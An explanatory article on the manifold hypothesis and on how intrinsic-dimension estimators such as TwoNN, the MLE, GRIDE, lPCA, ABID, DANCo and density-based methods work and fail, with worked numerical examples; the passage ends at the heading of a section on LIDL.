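# The manifold hypothesis and the testing of intrinsic dimension estimators on synthetic manifolds

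## What is the manifold hypothesis?

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that high-dimensional real-world data, such as photographs or recorded speech, lies on or near a surface of much lower dimension. For example, a greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 brightness values, and therefore one point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Suppose a program draws many pictures of the letter R in white on black, changing only its position, angle and size. Two numbers fix the position, one the angle and one the size. These four numbers determine all 4,096 brightness values, so the pictures lie on a four-dimensional surface within the larger space. This surface is curved. If it were flat, the point halfway between two pictures would normally be another picture of a single white R, but averaging an R on the left with an R on the right gives a picture of two grey Rs.

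The idea appeals to people in machine learning because of the curse of dimensionality, which means that the number of examples a method needs can grow exponentially with the number of coordinates. If each axis is cut into ten intervals, three axes give 1,000 cells to fill with data, and 4,096 axes give 10^4096, more than any data set could fill. The four parameters of the letter give only 10,000. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) collect theorems to this effect in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. One concerns kernel density estimation, which reconstructs a distribution by placing a small bump on every data point. The sample size it needs generally grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, but if the data lies on a surface, it grows exponentially only with the dimension of that surface. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also count the success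 of modern image generators as strong implicit support for the hypothesis, since the generators ought to fail without such structure.

That inference is uncertain, because structures other than a low-dimensional surface can also make learning easy. If all 4,096 coordinates varied independently, one could learn the distribution of each separately from a modest sample, even though the data would fill the whole space. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that the manifold hypothesis cannot hold for independent coordinates. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, though, and the same paper cites a 2008 finding by Carlsson and colleagues that three-by-three-pixel patches from natural images, each a point in nine dimensions, concentrate around a two-dimensional surface. A more informal argument for the hypothesis is that random pixel values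 almost never form a photograph, whereas a slightly deformed photograph still looks like one. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) attributes the low dimension of such data to constraints from physical laws.

The hypothesis is true by construction for the letter R. The claim that it holds for photographs in general is much broader, so *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) separates a local hypothesis about one data set from a global hypothesis about real-world data.

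### Manifolds and how they bend

A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like ordinary d-dimensional space around each of its points. More exactly, every point has a neighbourhood that can be mapped onto a piece of d-dimensional space by a continuous map with a continuous inverse. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, is a one-dimensional manifold because the distance along the curve locates any point on it. The Swiss roll, a favourite test case in this field, is a flat sheet rolled into a spiral, and two numbers locate a point on the sheet. The surface of a sphere is also two-dimensional. Latitude and longitude work as coordinates everywhere except at the poles, where a second map is needed.

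All three lie in ordinary space, so their ambient dimension D, the number of coordinates used to record each point, is three. Their intrinsic dimensions d are one, two and two. The difference D − d is the codimension, which is two for the helix and 4,092 for the pictures of the letter.

Near any one point, a smooth manifold is almost flat. The flat d-dimensional space that fits it best there is the tangent space, which is a line for the helix and a plane for the sphere. The fit gets worse with distance. On a sphere of radius 1, moving 0.1 along the tangent plane from the point of contact leaves a gap of about 0.005 to the surface below, while moving 0.5 leaves a gap of about 0.13. Many dimension estimators rely on the flat approximation, so they need close neighbours.

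Curvature measures how quickly the fit worsens away from the point. For a curve, it is one divided by the radius of the circle that most closely matches the curve at that point. A surface can bend differently in different directions. A cylinder, for example, curves around its axis but not along it. In high dimensions, a manifold can bend in many more ways. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, count d(D − d) principal curvatures at each point, one for every pairing of a direction along the manifold with a direction away from it. This gives 16,368 for the letter.

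Curvature measures how sharply a manifold bends but not how close it passes to itself. The reach accounts for both. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, use the mathematician Herbert Federer's definition: the reach is the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the manifold. A plane has infinite reach, and a sphere's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally far from every point on the surface. On a Swiss roll, a point midway between two layers has a nearest point on each, so the reach is at most half the gap between layers, however gently the sheet bends. Aamari and colleagues proved that either a sharp bend or a narrow gap determines the reach of any smooth, closed manifold.

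### Dimension at a point

Counting coordinates works for a surface that somebody has described. For data, one needs a definition that starts from probabilities. The usual choice is the pointwise dimension, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, credit to a 1982 paper by Young:

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}$$

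Here μ(B(x, r)) is the probability that a data point falls within distance r of x. If the data spreads evenly over a sheet, that probability is close to c·r² for some constant c, since the area of a disc grows with the square of its radius. Dividing its logarithm, 2 log r + log c, by log r gives 2 plus a term that vanishes as r shrinks, so the limit is 2. The same calculation gives 1 for a curve. Halving the radius divides the probability by 2 on a curve, by 4 on a sheet and by 2^d on a d-dimensional manifold.

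The limit as r goes to zero matters because larger balls can include points from other parts of the manifold. On a Swiss roll, a ball wider than the gap between layers also includes points from the next layer, and the probability then grows faster than r². With a finite sample, r can't go to zero, because a small enough ball contains no other data. Every estimator therefore works at some scale, and its estimate can change with that scale.

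Mathematicians have other definitions of dimension. Box-counting dimension describes how the number of small cubes needed to cover a set grows as the cubes shrink. Hausdorff dimension refines this by allowing pieces of different sizes, and topological dimension depends only on how covering sets must overlap. Correlation dimension uses the probability that two random data points lie within a given distance of each other. For a smooth manifold with a probability density on it, all of these give the same whole number d, as Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*. The definitions can disagree on rougher sets. The Cantor set, formed by removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever, has topological dimension 0 but Hausdorff dimension of about 0.63. Two estimators based on different definitions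 are therefore guaranteed to be estimating the same number only if the data comes from a smooth manifold.

### On or near, one or several

In its exact form, the hypothesis is that all of the probability lies on the manifold. Real measurements contain noise, so a weaker version requires only that most of the probability lie close to it. Adding a little independent noise to every pixel of the letter pictures gives the data some thickness in all 4,096 directions, so the pointwise dimension is 4,096 at radii well below the noise level. If the pictures are stored as whole-number grey levels, as they are in image files, a ball with a radius below one grey level contains only copies of the same image, and the dimension is zero. The intended answer, four, appears only at radii above the noise level and below the distance at which the surface bends. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues defend the exact version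 as a useful first approximation, even if it is slightly wrong.

A second choice is whether to assume one manifold or several. A single connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) consider this implausible for MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. An 8 surely has more ways to vary than a 1. They propose that image data lies on a union of separate manifolds whose dimensions may differ. They argue that the manifolds are separate because one can probably morph any 2 into any other 2 through a series of legible 2s, while the path from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither.

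Brown and colleagues also tested whether the digits form separate pieces. A network that turns random noise into images by a continuous map cannot produce a set that falls into separate pieces. If the digits do form such a set, one network per class should therefore outperform a single network for all of them, given the same computing budget. On MNIST, using one network per class lowered a standard score for the distance between generated and real images (lower is better) from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the data at random raised it to 23.7. The results followed the same pattern on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten classes. On street-view house numbers, the differences were within the error bars. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, splitting by class made the results clearly worse, which Brown and colleagues attributed to having too few images per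 class. The tests give decent evidence for separate pieces in three of the five data sets.

### Why a finite data set has no dimension of its own

All of these definitions assign a dimension to a distribution, or to the set that supports it. Binnie and colleagues show that the smallest number of parameters that describe a data set does not work as a definition of its dimension, because one can draw a single curve through any finite set of points, in any number of dimensions. A thousand images therefore lie on a one-dimensional manifold. They also lie in a flat space of at most 999 dimensions, because N points never span more than N − 1. The points alone are no basis for choosing between these descriptions, or any in between.

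Only a limit on how sharply the manifold may bend rules out the curve. If 10,000 points are scattered at random over a unit square, neighbours are roughly 0.01 apart, so a curve that visits all the points must be about 100 units long. In general, its length grows like the square root of the number of points. To fit into the square, the curve has to run back and forth in tight rows, and the gaps between the rows force its reach below about 0.01. Assuming in advance that the reach is at least 0.1 therefore rules the curve out. Without any such assumption, collecting more points doesn't help, because a more crumpled curve can always pass through all of them.

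*Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman, 2016) turned this reasoning into a theorem. Its procedure for distinguishing a curve from something of higher dimension computes the shortest path through all the data points and checks whether it stays under a fixed length. The path always does so if the points come from a curve of bounded reach, but otherwise exceeds that length as data accumulates. For manifolds of any dimension, the paper proves that the best possible estimator errs, in the worst case, with probability at most (C·n^(−1/(D−1)))^n, where n is the number of data points and C depends on D, on the reach and on how evenly the data spreads. For fixed C, this bound falls to zero extremely fast as n grows.

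The theorem guarantees little for images. MNIST has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images, and 60,000 to the power 1/783 is about 1.014. The bound is informative only if C is smaller than that, and C grows as the reach shrinks. The theorem also assumes data without noise, and Kim and colleagues call the practical performance of their procedure questionable. The dependence on reach does carry over to practice, because a tightly folded manifold of low dimension is hard for any estimator to distinguish from a smoother one of higher dimension.

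### The history of the idea and the present dispute

The idea is older than its name. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues trace it to Boltzmann machines in 1985, whose inventors wanted to learn the constraints that govern complex data, and to some of the first autoencoders in 1991, networks that compress data through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. It became a research programme around 2000, when Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford introduced Isomap in *A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2000). Isomap links each data point to its near neighbours, approximates distance along the surface by the shortest route through these links, and looks for a low-dimensional layout that preserves those distances. From 698 artificial images of a face, each with 4,096 pixels, it recovered the three quantities the experimenters had varied: left-right pose, up-down pose and the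 direction of the light. It also found the two dimensions of the Swiss roll, where principal component analysis, the classical method that fits a flat space to the data, had failed.

In both of these cases the right answer was known beforehand. But Tenenbaum and colleagues did not expect a thousand handwritten 2s from MNIST to have the same dimension throughout. They found tendrils sticking out of the main mass of points where writers had added an extra stroke or flourish.

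Cayton (2005), in *Algorithms for manifold learning*, gave the idea its classic wording, that "the dimensionality of many data sets is only artificially high". He added that the extent to which real data has this structure was "still being explored". The term is still used loosely. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) treats it as a collective label for many assumptions about geometric structure in data, and quotes Cayton to convey the general idea they share. The 2013 paper on testing the hypothesis stated it precisely enough to test statistically, but in 2026 Schulte and Rügamer still described its validity as debated.

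The debate persists partly because measurements have not settled it. Every study of image data in the survey by Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension orders of magnitude below the number of pixels, but different estimators give widely different values for the same data, including MNIST. Das, Iosue and Albert (2025) conclude in *HomID* that either the hypothesis is wrong or the estimators are biased. A third possibility is that the data lies only near a manifold, or on several, in which case two estimators working at different scales may disagree without either being wrong. Nobody knows the true dimension of MNIST, so it cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. To find out how much of the disagreement is due to estimator bias, researchers have to test the estimators on data whose dimension they chose in advance.

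## How is dimension estimated from distances and directions?

In d dimensions, the number of data points within distance r of a given point grows as r^d. Most estimators start from this law, which underlies the pointwise dimension. Counting points in small balls is unreliable because such balls hold few points, so the usual methods instead measure the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours, or the angles between the directions to those neighbours, and combine the results over the whole data set.

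Nearly all of these estimators rely on what Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call the flatness assumption. Under this idealisation, a point's k nearest neighbours are uniformly distributed in a d-dimensional ball centred on that point in the tangent space. The neighbourhood must therefore be nearly flat, with nearly constant data density and no edge of the manifold cutting through it. Most methods also treat the measurements at different points as independent.

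### The ratio of two distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, made the neighbourhood as small as possible. Their estimator, TwoNN, uses only the ratio m = r₂/r₁ of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours. Exactly one data point lies closer than r₂, and under the flatness assumption it is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The ratio exceeds m when that point lies within r₂/m of the centre. This smaller ball has a fraction m^(−d) of the volume, so the probability that the ratio is at most m is

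$$F(m)=1-m^{-d}$$

The ratio of the distances from a point to its second and first nearest neighbours doesn't depend on the density of the data, because crowding shrinks both distances by the same factor. On a two-dimensional sheet, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for one point in 1,024.

To estimate d, one looks for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. Differentiating F gives the probability density d·m^(−d−1), and the logarithm of the likelihood of N independent ratios is N ln d − (d + 1) Σ ln mᵢ. It is largest when

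$$\hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln m_i}$$

Suppose five points have ratios of 1.10, 1.25, 1.45, 1.80 and 2.60. Their natural logarithms are 0.095, 0.223, 0.372, 0.588 and 0.956, which sum to 2.233, so the estimate is 5/2.233, or about 2.2. In *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022) replace the number of ratios, N, in the numerator with N − 1 to remove a slight upward bias, which gives 1.8. With only five points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 4.6. The relative standard error falls in proportion to 1/√N, reaching about 2% for 2,500 independent ratios.

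Facco and colleagues originally fitted a line instead. If F has the form above, plotting −ln(1 − F) against ln m gives a straight line through the origin with slope d. They sorted the ratios, used each one's rank to estimate F, and fitted the line after discarding the largest 10% of ratios. Discarding these ratios matters when a few points lie far from all the others. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many such outliers, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest 10%. On a Swiss roll, the slope was 2.01 either way.

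The distribution also shows why high dimensions are hard to estimate. Setting F(m) to one half gives a median ratio of 2^(1/d). *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives the inverse, d = ln 2/ln m, which turns the median of the five ratios above, 1.45, into an estimate of 1.9. The median ratio is 1.41 for d = 2, 1.07 for d = 10 and 1.01 for d = 70. A distortion that adds 0.002 to the median ratio lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.99 in two dimensions, but from 70 to about 58 in 70 dimensions.

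TwoNN requires constant density only out to each point's second-nearest neighbour, which gets closer as more data is collected. When density is not constant, the estimate is too high if the number of points within distance r grows faster than r^d over the distances used, and too low if it grows more slowly. The estimate is therefore too high at a point in a sparse gap between two dense regions and too low at a peak of density. The same rule applies to the other distance-based methods below.

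Edges usually push estimates down. If we take the part of a uniformly filled cube within distance r of one of its points and shrink it by half towards that point, the copy has 2^(−d) of the original volume and, because the cube is convex, still lies inside the cube. The ball of radius r/2 therefore holds at least 2^(−d) of what the ball of radius r holds, and more if the larger ball sticks out of the cube. So the number of points grows at most as fast as r^d, and the estimate can only be too low on average. Facco and colleagues nevertheless report that TwoNN overestimates the dimension of cubes, and attribute this to the edges. This is hard to reconcile with the geometry, or with the conclusion of Binnie and colleagues that even the best estimator will tend to underestimate the dimension of balls and cubes.

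The edge effect is severe for balls and cubes in high dimensions, because nearly all of their volume is close to the surface. The outermost 5% of a ball's radius contains 10% of the volume in two dimensions and 97% in 70. Binnie and colleagues point out that high dimension alone does not cause this. Extending a (d − 1)-dimensional sphere along an interval, as a circle extends into a tube, produces a shape whose share of volume near the edge is the same for every d.

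The assumption of independence also fails, since neighbouring points often share their nearest neighbours. This can make confidence intervals too narrow, but it introduces no systematic error because it does not change the average of ln m. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, cites tests in which removing the shared neighbours barely changed the estimates.

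### Using more neighbours

The argument for two neighbours extends to any number. Let T_k be the distance to the kth nearest neighbour. The k − 1 nearer points lie at random inside that ball, and for each of them, the ratio of T_k to its own distance again has the distribution 1 − m^(−d). The older and more widely used MLE is the resulting maximum likelihood estimate. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived it by treating the number of neighbours within a growing distance as a Poisson process, a standard model for random counts. At each point x, the estimate is

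$$\hat d_k(x)=\left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

One finds the k nearest neighbours of every data point, computes this value at each point, and averages the results. Levina and Bickel took the arithmetic mean over points, and then over all k from 10 to 20.

The ordinary average is too high even under ideal conditions. The expected value at each point is d(k − 1)/(k − 2), which is 12.5% too high for k = 10 and double the true value for k = 3. Dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 inside the brackets corrects this. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed a different remedy in a comment on the method in 2005. If one treats all points as independent and writes down a single likelihood for the whole data set, the best estimate is the harmonic mean of the local ones, in which one averages the reciprocals and then inverts:

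$$\hat d=\frac{N(k-1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\ln\left(T_k(x_i)/T_j(x_i)\right)}$$

With k = 2, this is the TwoNN formula. The five ratios from the earlier example give local estimates of 10.5, 4.5, 2.7, 1.7 and 1.0. Their ordinary mean is 4.1 and their harmonic mean is 2.2. A point whose two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away produces a very large local estimate, which dominates the ordinary mean.

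A larger k reduces the variance of each local estimate, which is about d²/(k − 3), but it also requires a larger ball. In high dimensions, that ball is no longer local. If 1,000 points are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, the ten nearest neighbours of the central point lie within about 0.1 in two dimensions, 0.63 in ten and 0.79 in twenty. Over such large distances, curvature, edges and changes of density can all affect the estimate. On samples from Gaussian distributions, Levina and Bickel found estimates that were much too high for very small k, close to the truth at about k = 10 in five dimensions, and increasingly low for larger k. The shortfall grew with the dimension and shrank with more data. Removing points near the edges helped little, and they concluded that the main problem was too little data.

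Larger neighbourhoods can lead to overestimates as well as underestimates. Binnie and colleagues compared the MLE's estimates on a six-dimensional sphere and on the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, which is also a six-dimensional manifold. As k grew, the estimates settled below six on the sphere and above six on the rotations.

GRIDE, which Denti and colleagues developed from TwoNN, also uses one ratio per point, but the user chooses which two neighbours to compare. If m is the ratio of the distance to neighbour n₂ to the distance to the closer neighbour n₁, its probability density is

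$$f(m)=\frac{d\,(m^{d}-1)^{\,n_2-n_1-1}}{B(n_2-n_1,\,n_1)\;m^{(n_2-1)d+1}},\qquad m>1$$

where B is the beta function, which makes the total probability equal to one. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 gives TwoNN again. In general, there is no formula for the best d, and a computer searches for the value that maximises the likelihood of all the observed ratios. A common choice is n₂ = 2n₁. The ball then has to double its count of points between the two distances, so the ratio is close to 2^(1/d) when n₁ is large.

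GRIDE is meant to measure dimension at a chosen scale. On 5,000 noisy points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, whose true dimension is one, TwoNN gave 2.99, because a point's two nearest neighbours are closer than the noise is wide. GRIDE gave 1.56 with neighbours 250 and 500, and 1.00 with neighbours 750 and 1,500. Applying TwoNN to a small random part of the data, as Facco and colleagues suggested, also reaches a larger scale, but it discards most of the points. With a random thousandth of the spiral's points, the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 4.4. GRIDE, however, requires the neighbourhood to be flat and evenly filled out to neighbour n₂. When it isn't, GRIDE errs in the same directions as the MLE at large k.

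### Pairs and networks of points

CorrInt, the correlation integral estimator, comes from the study of chaotic systems and fixes the distance instead of the number of neighbours. Let C(r) be the fraction of all pairs of data points that lie less than r apart. For small r, it grows as r^d, so two distances are enough for an estimate:

$$\hat d=\frac{\ln C(r_2)-\ln C(r_1)}{\ln r_2-\ln r_1}$$

If doubling the distance raises the number of close pairs from 300 to 2,400, a factor of 2³, the estimated dimension is three. People often plot ln C(r) against ln r and measure the slope of the straight part. The method counts pairs over the whole data set, so it gives most weight to dense regions. Edges lower the estimate because points near them have fewer partners at larger distances. A single central peak of density also lowers it, because moving outwards from a typical point in the peak soon leads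 to emptier regions.

The choice of distances can determine the estimate. Levina and Bickel applied CorrInt to 481 video frames of a rotating hand and found two straight parts in the plot, one giving a dimension of 19.7 and the other 3.9. On samples from spheres, CorrInt had a smaller bias than the MLE, but its standard deviation was at least ten times as large.

The number of points also limits the slope between any two distances. A thousand points form 499,500 pairs. If at least one pair is closer than r₁, the count of pairs within that distance can grow at most 499,500-fold by r₂, so the estimate cannot exceed 5.7 when r₂ is ten times r₁. Narrowing the range so that r₂ is twice r₁ raises this limit to 18.9, though the slope then depends on fewer pairs. A published formula gives a similar limit for the method as a whole, based on the smallest distance considered and the diameter of the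 data set. Binnie and colleagues object that the formula assumes the count grows as r^d up to the diameter, which generally does not happen.

Persistent-homology dimension is estimated from how fast the length of a network connecting the points grows as points are added. Persistent homology records how the shape of a point set changes as one joins points at increasing distances. In its simplest form, it records the distances at which separate clusters merge, which are the lengths of the links in the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects all the points. The total length of this tree grows as n^(1 − 1/d) for n points, so in the plane, quadrupling the number of points doubles the length. In the procedure Binnie and colleagues describe, one computes the total length for random subsamples of different sizes, plots its logarithm against the logarithm of n, measures the slope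 s, and returns 1/(1 − s). The underlying theorem allows the density to vary but holds only in the limit of many points. In finite samples, points near an edge have longer links, and their share falls as n grows, which makes the slope too shallow and the estimate too low. Noise raises the estimate. In high dimensions, the slope is so close to one that small errors in it cause large errors in the estimate. For d = 70, the slope is 0.986; measuring it as 0.996 would give an estimate of 250, and overestimating it by 0.02 would give a negative one.

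### Counting directions

Local principal component analysis, or lPCA, estimates the tangent space at each point. It takes the point and its k nearest neighbours, finds the direction in which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues of the neighbourhood's covariance matrix, a table of how the coordinates vary together. For points spread evenly over a flat d-dimensional ball of radius R, the first d eigenvalues are R²/(d + 2) and the rest are zero. The local estimate of dimension is the number of large eigenvalues, and the final estimate is usually the average over all points.

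With real neighbourhoods, someone has to decide which eigenvalues count as large. A rule that Fukunaga and Olsen proposed in 1971 keeps those above a fixed fraction of the largest, often 5%. Other rules stop at the first big drop between consecutive eigenvalues, keep enough of them to reach a fixed share of the total variance, or keep those above the mean. If the eigenvalues are 4.0, 3.3, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.15, the 5% rule gives three dimensions. The first big drop comes after the second eigenvalue, and only the first two are above the mean of 1.6, so both of those rules give two. A variance target of 90% also gives two, but a target of 95% gives three.

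Some methods avoid a fixed threshold. One shuffles each coordinate separately across the points in the neighbourhood, which destroys any relation between coordinates, and keeps only the eigenvalues that exceed those of the shuffled data. Another, which Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux credit to Lim and colleagues, compares the observed eigenvalues with the ideal pattern for each possible dimension q and picks the closest match. The ideal pattern is q eigenvalues of R²/(q + 2) followed by zeros. This second method relies more heavily than a fixed threshold does on the neighbourhood being an evenly filled ball.

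lPCA tolerates uneven density and edges better than the distance methods do. Half a ball still extends in d directions, even if its variance is smaller in one of them. The main threats are bending and unequal spread. Bending adds variance outside the tangent space and can raise the count. On a smooth manifold, the gap between the surface and the tangent space grows as the square of the distance, so halving the radius of the neighbourhood cuts the unwanted eigenvalues to a quarter of their size relative to the real ones. Unequal spread lowers the count. Since eigenvalues are squared lengths, the 5% rule drops any direction in which the neighbourhood's spread is less than 22% of its widest spread.

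lPCA can never return more than k, because a point and its k neighbours span at most k dimensions. All further eigenvalues are exactly zero, whatever the threshold. With k = 20 on a 70-dimensional manifold, the estimate is at most 20 at every point, so averaging over more points doesn't help. TwoNN has no such limit even though it uses only two neighbours. It pools lengths rather than counting directions, and a median ratio of 1.01 gives an estimate of about 70. It can even return a value above the ambient dimension, since D appears nowhere in its formula.

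In practice, k has to be well above d, because with few neighbours the eigenvalues are unequal by chance even if the true variances are all the same. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random covariance matrices, the smallest of the d eigenvalues along the manifold is only about 3% of the largest when k is twice d and d is large. The 5% rule would then miss some dimensions of a perfectly flat manifold. To keep them all, k must be about 2.5 times d. For d = 70, that means 175 neighbours, all close enough for the manifold to look flat.

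### Measuring angles

The angles between the directions to a point's neighbours also depend on the dimension. On a line, any two neighbours lie in the same direction or in opposite ones, while in a high-dimensional space two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. *ABID* (Thordsen and Schubert, 2020) estimates dimension from these angles, using distances only to find the neighbours. In d dimensions, the squared components of a unit vector along perpendicular axes add up to one. For a random direction, each squared component averages 1/d, so the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions also averages 1/d. ABID takes the directions from a point to its k nearest neighbours, averages the squared cosines over all pairs, and inverts the result, so an average of 0.1 gives an estimate of ten.

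The average includes each direction paired with itself, for which the cosine is one. Thordsen and Schubert proved that this keeps the estimate from exceeding the number of dimensions that the directions span, which is at most k. They arranged the cosines in a k-by-k matrix. The diagonal entries are all one, so the eigenvalues add up to k. If the directions span s dimensions, only s eigenvalues are nonzero, and the sum of their squares is smallest, at k²/s, when they are all equal. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared cosines, so the average squared cosine is at least 1/s and the estimate is at most s.

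This protection against overestimates causes underestimates when k is small. Under ideal conditions, the self-pairs reduce the estimate to about kd/(k + d − 1). With k = 20, the estimate is 6.9 for a true dimension of 10 and 15.7 for a true dimension of 70. Leaving out the self-pairs corrects the average squared cosine, but the estimate can then exceed the true dimension by a factor of up to (k − 1)/(k − d), if k is larger than d. Thordsen and Schubert calculate that keeping the excess below one dimension takes about d² neighbours.

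ABID assumes that the neighbours surround the point evenly. If they cluster in some directions, the squared cosines rise and the estimate falls. If the manifold bends, the neighbours spread into new directions and the estimate rises. Distance methods can err the opposite way at the same point. In Thordsen and Schubert's example, a point lies well outside a two-dimensional cloud. All its neighbours are about equally far away, so the distance ratios are close to one, and a distance-based method gave an estimate of 9.78. The neighbours also lie in nearly the same direction, so ABID gave 1.18.

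Expected simplex skewness, or ESS, measures angles from the centre of the neighbourhood instead of from a data point. Its simplest version forms triangles from the centre and two neighbours, and divides each triangle's area by that of a right-angled triangle with the same two sides at the centre, which gives the sine of the angle there. The expected value of this ratio is 0 on a line, 0.64 in a plane, 0.79 in three dimensions and 0.95 in ten, and approaches 1 as the dimension grows. The estimator averages the ratio over many triangles, with more weight on long sides, because the position of the centre strongly affects the angles between short ones. It then finds the dimension whose expected value matches this average, interpolating between whole numbers. Other versions use more neighbours per shape and compare volumes instead of areas.

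Like ABID, ESS assumes that the points spread evenly in all directions within a flat ball. Its estimate falls if the points crowd into some directions and rises if the manifold bends into new ones. Unlike ABID, it never pairs a neighbour with itself, so k does not cap the result. However, the expected value of the quantity it averages rises by only 0.005 between ten and eleven dimensions, so the average must be accurate to tell them apart.

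### Calibrating against samples of known dimension

The formulas so far give the right answer for an ideal neighbourhood. DANCo, which Ceruti, Bassis and colleagues (2012), in *DANCo*, designed for high dimensions and limited data, instead looks for artificial data that gives the same measurements as the real data. It combines distances and angles in four steps:

1. For each point, it divides the distance to the nearest neighbour by the distance to neighbour k + 1. Under the flatness assumption, each of the k points inside the larger ball is farther away than a fraction ρ of its radius with probability 1 − ρ^d, so this ratio exceeds ρ with probability (1 − ρ^d)^k. Fitting this distribution to the observed ratios gives a first estimate of dimension.
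2. It measures the angles between all pairs of neighbours and fits a von Mises distribution, the equivalent of a bell curve for angles. The fit gives a mean angle and a concentration, which is high when the angles cluster tightly. The concentration approaches d in high dimensions.
3. For each candidate dimension m, it generates as many points as there are in the data, spread evenly over an m-dimensional ball, and computes the same three numbers.
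4. It returns the m whose distributions are closest to those of the data. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. DANCo adds the divergence for distances to the one for angles.

The first estimate may well be too low, but this does little harm if the estimates for the reference samples are too low in the same way. For example, if the distance fit gives 50 for both the data and a 70-dimensional ball with the same number of points, that is evidence that the data's dimension is 70. The angles provide a second check. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) note that in small samples, distance-based estimates tend to be too low and angle-based ones too high. Ceruti and colleagues had expected the two errors to roughly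 offset each other.

DANCo can require a lot of computation because it may have to simulate every dimension up to D. A faster version interpolates between reference samples computed in advance. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) uses a simpler calibration. It takes the logarithm of the logarithm of a distance ratio and reverses the sign. The average of this value over all points increases linearly with ln d, and the method learns the slope and intercept for each sample size.

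DANCo's correction works well only to the extent that the data resemble a uniformly filled ball. Binnie and colleagues found that estimators do not always underestimate. CorrInt, for example, is accurate on sets of rotations, so correcting it for the low values it gives on other shapes would make its estimates for rotations worse. Huang and colleagues constructed a clearer failure, using 70-dimensional data in 100 coordinates with some points much farther from the centre than others. DANCo's standard procedure gave an estimate of 22.8, which rose to 71.9 when they rescaled the points to remove this variation. On the original data, matching only the concentration of the angles and not their mean raised the estimate to 66.7, so most of the error came from comparing the mean angle with that of a ball.

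## How do generative models estimate dimension?

Neighbour methods fail in thousands of dimensions because even the nearest neighbours are far away. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the nearest of 10,000 other points is typically about 12 away. Tempczyk, Michaluk and colleagues (2022), in *LIDL*, ran the usual estimators on samples of 10,000 points from cubes and Gaussian distributions of up to 4,000 dimensions. Only ESS was accurate above about 100 dimensions. They left out DANCo because it would have taken several weeks.

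A generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of a data set well enough to produce new examples. Because it learns from all the data, it can estimate the density even where the nearest data point is far away. One can then measure how that density changes over distances much shorter than the gaps between data points.

### The effect of noise on density

Data that lies exactly on a manifold has no ordinary density in the surrounding space, because the manifold has zero volume there. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to every coordinate gives it one. If μ is the distribution of the clean data, the density of the noisy data at a point x is

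$$\rho_s(x)=(2\pi s^2)^{-D/2}\int e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2s^2}\,d\mu(y)$$

Only data within a few multiples of s contributes much to the integral. For small s, the integral therefore grows as s^d, just as the probability in a small ball grows as r^d. The factor in front of it is proportional to s^(−D). Multiplying the two and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\rho_s(x)\approx(d-D)\log s+\text{constant}$$

Tempczyk and colleagues proved that the error in this formula stays bounded as s shrinks, so the slope of log density against log s approaches d − D. In a plane, for example, doubling the noise level s hardly changes the density in the middle of a filled square, halves it in the middle of a line segment, and quarters it at an isolated point. If the data has 100 coordinates and doubling s lowers the natural logarithm of the density by 62.4, the slope is −62.4/ln 2 ≈ −90, and the intrinsic dimension is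 100 − 90 = 10.

*On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) proved the same result for uniform noise on a ball. The noisy density at a point is then the probability in the ball around it divided by the ball's volume, so the slope gives the pointwise dimension. Gaussian noise replaces the ball's sharp edge with a gradual falloff.

### LIDL: several flows

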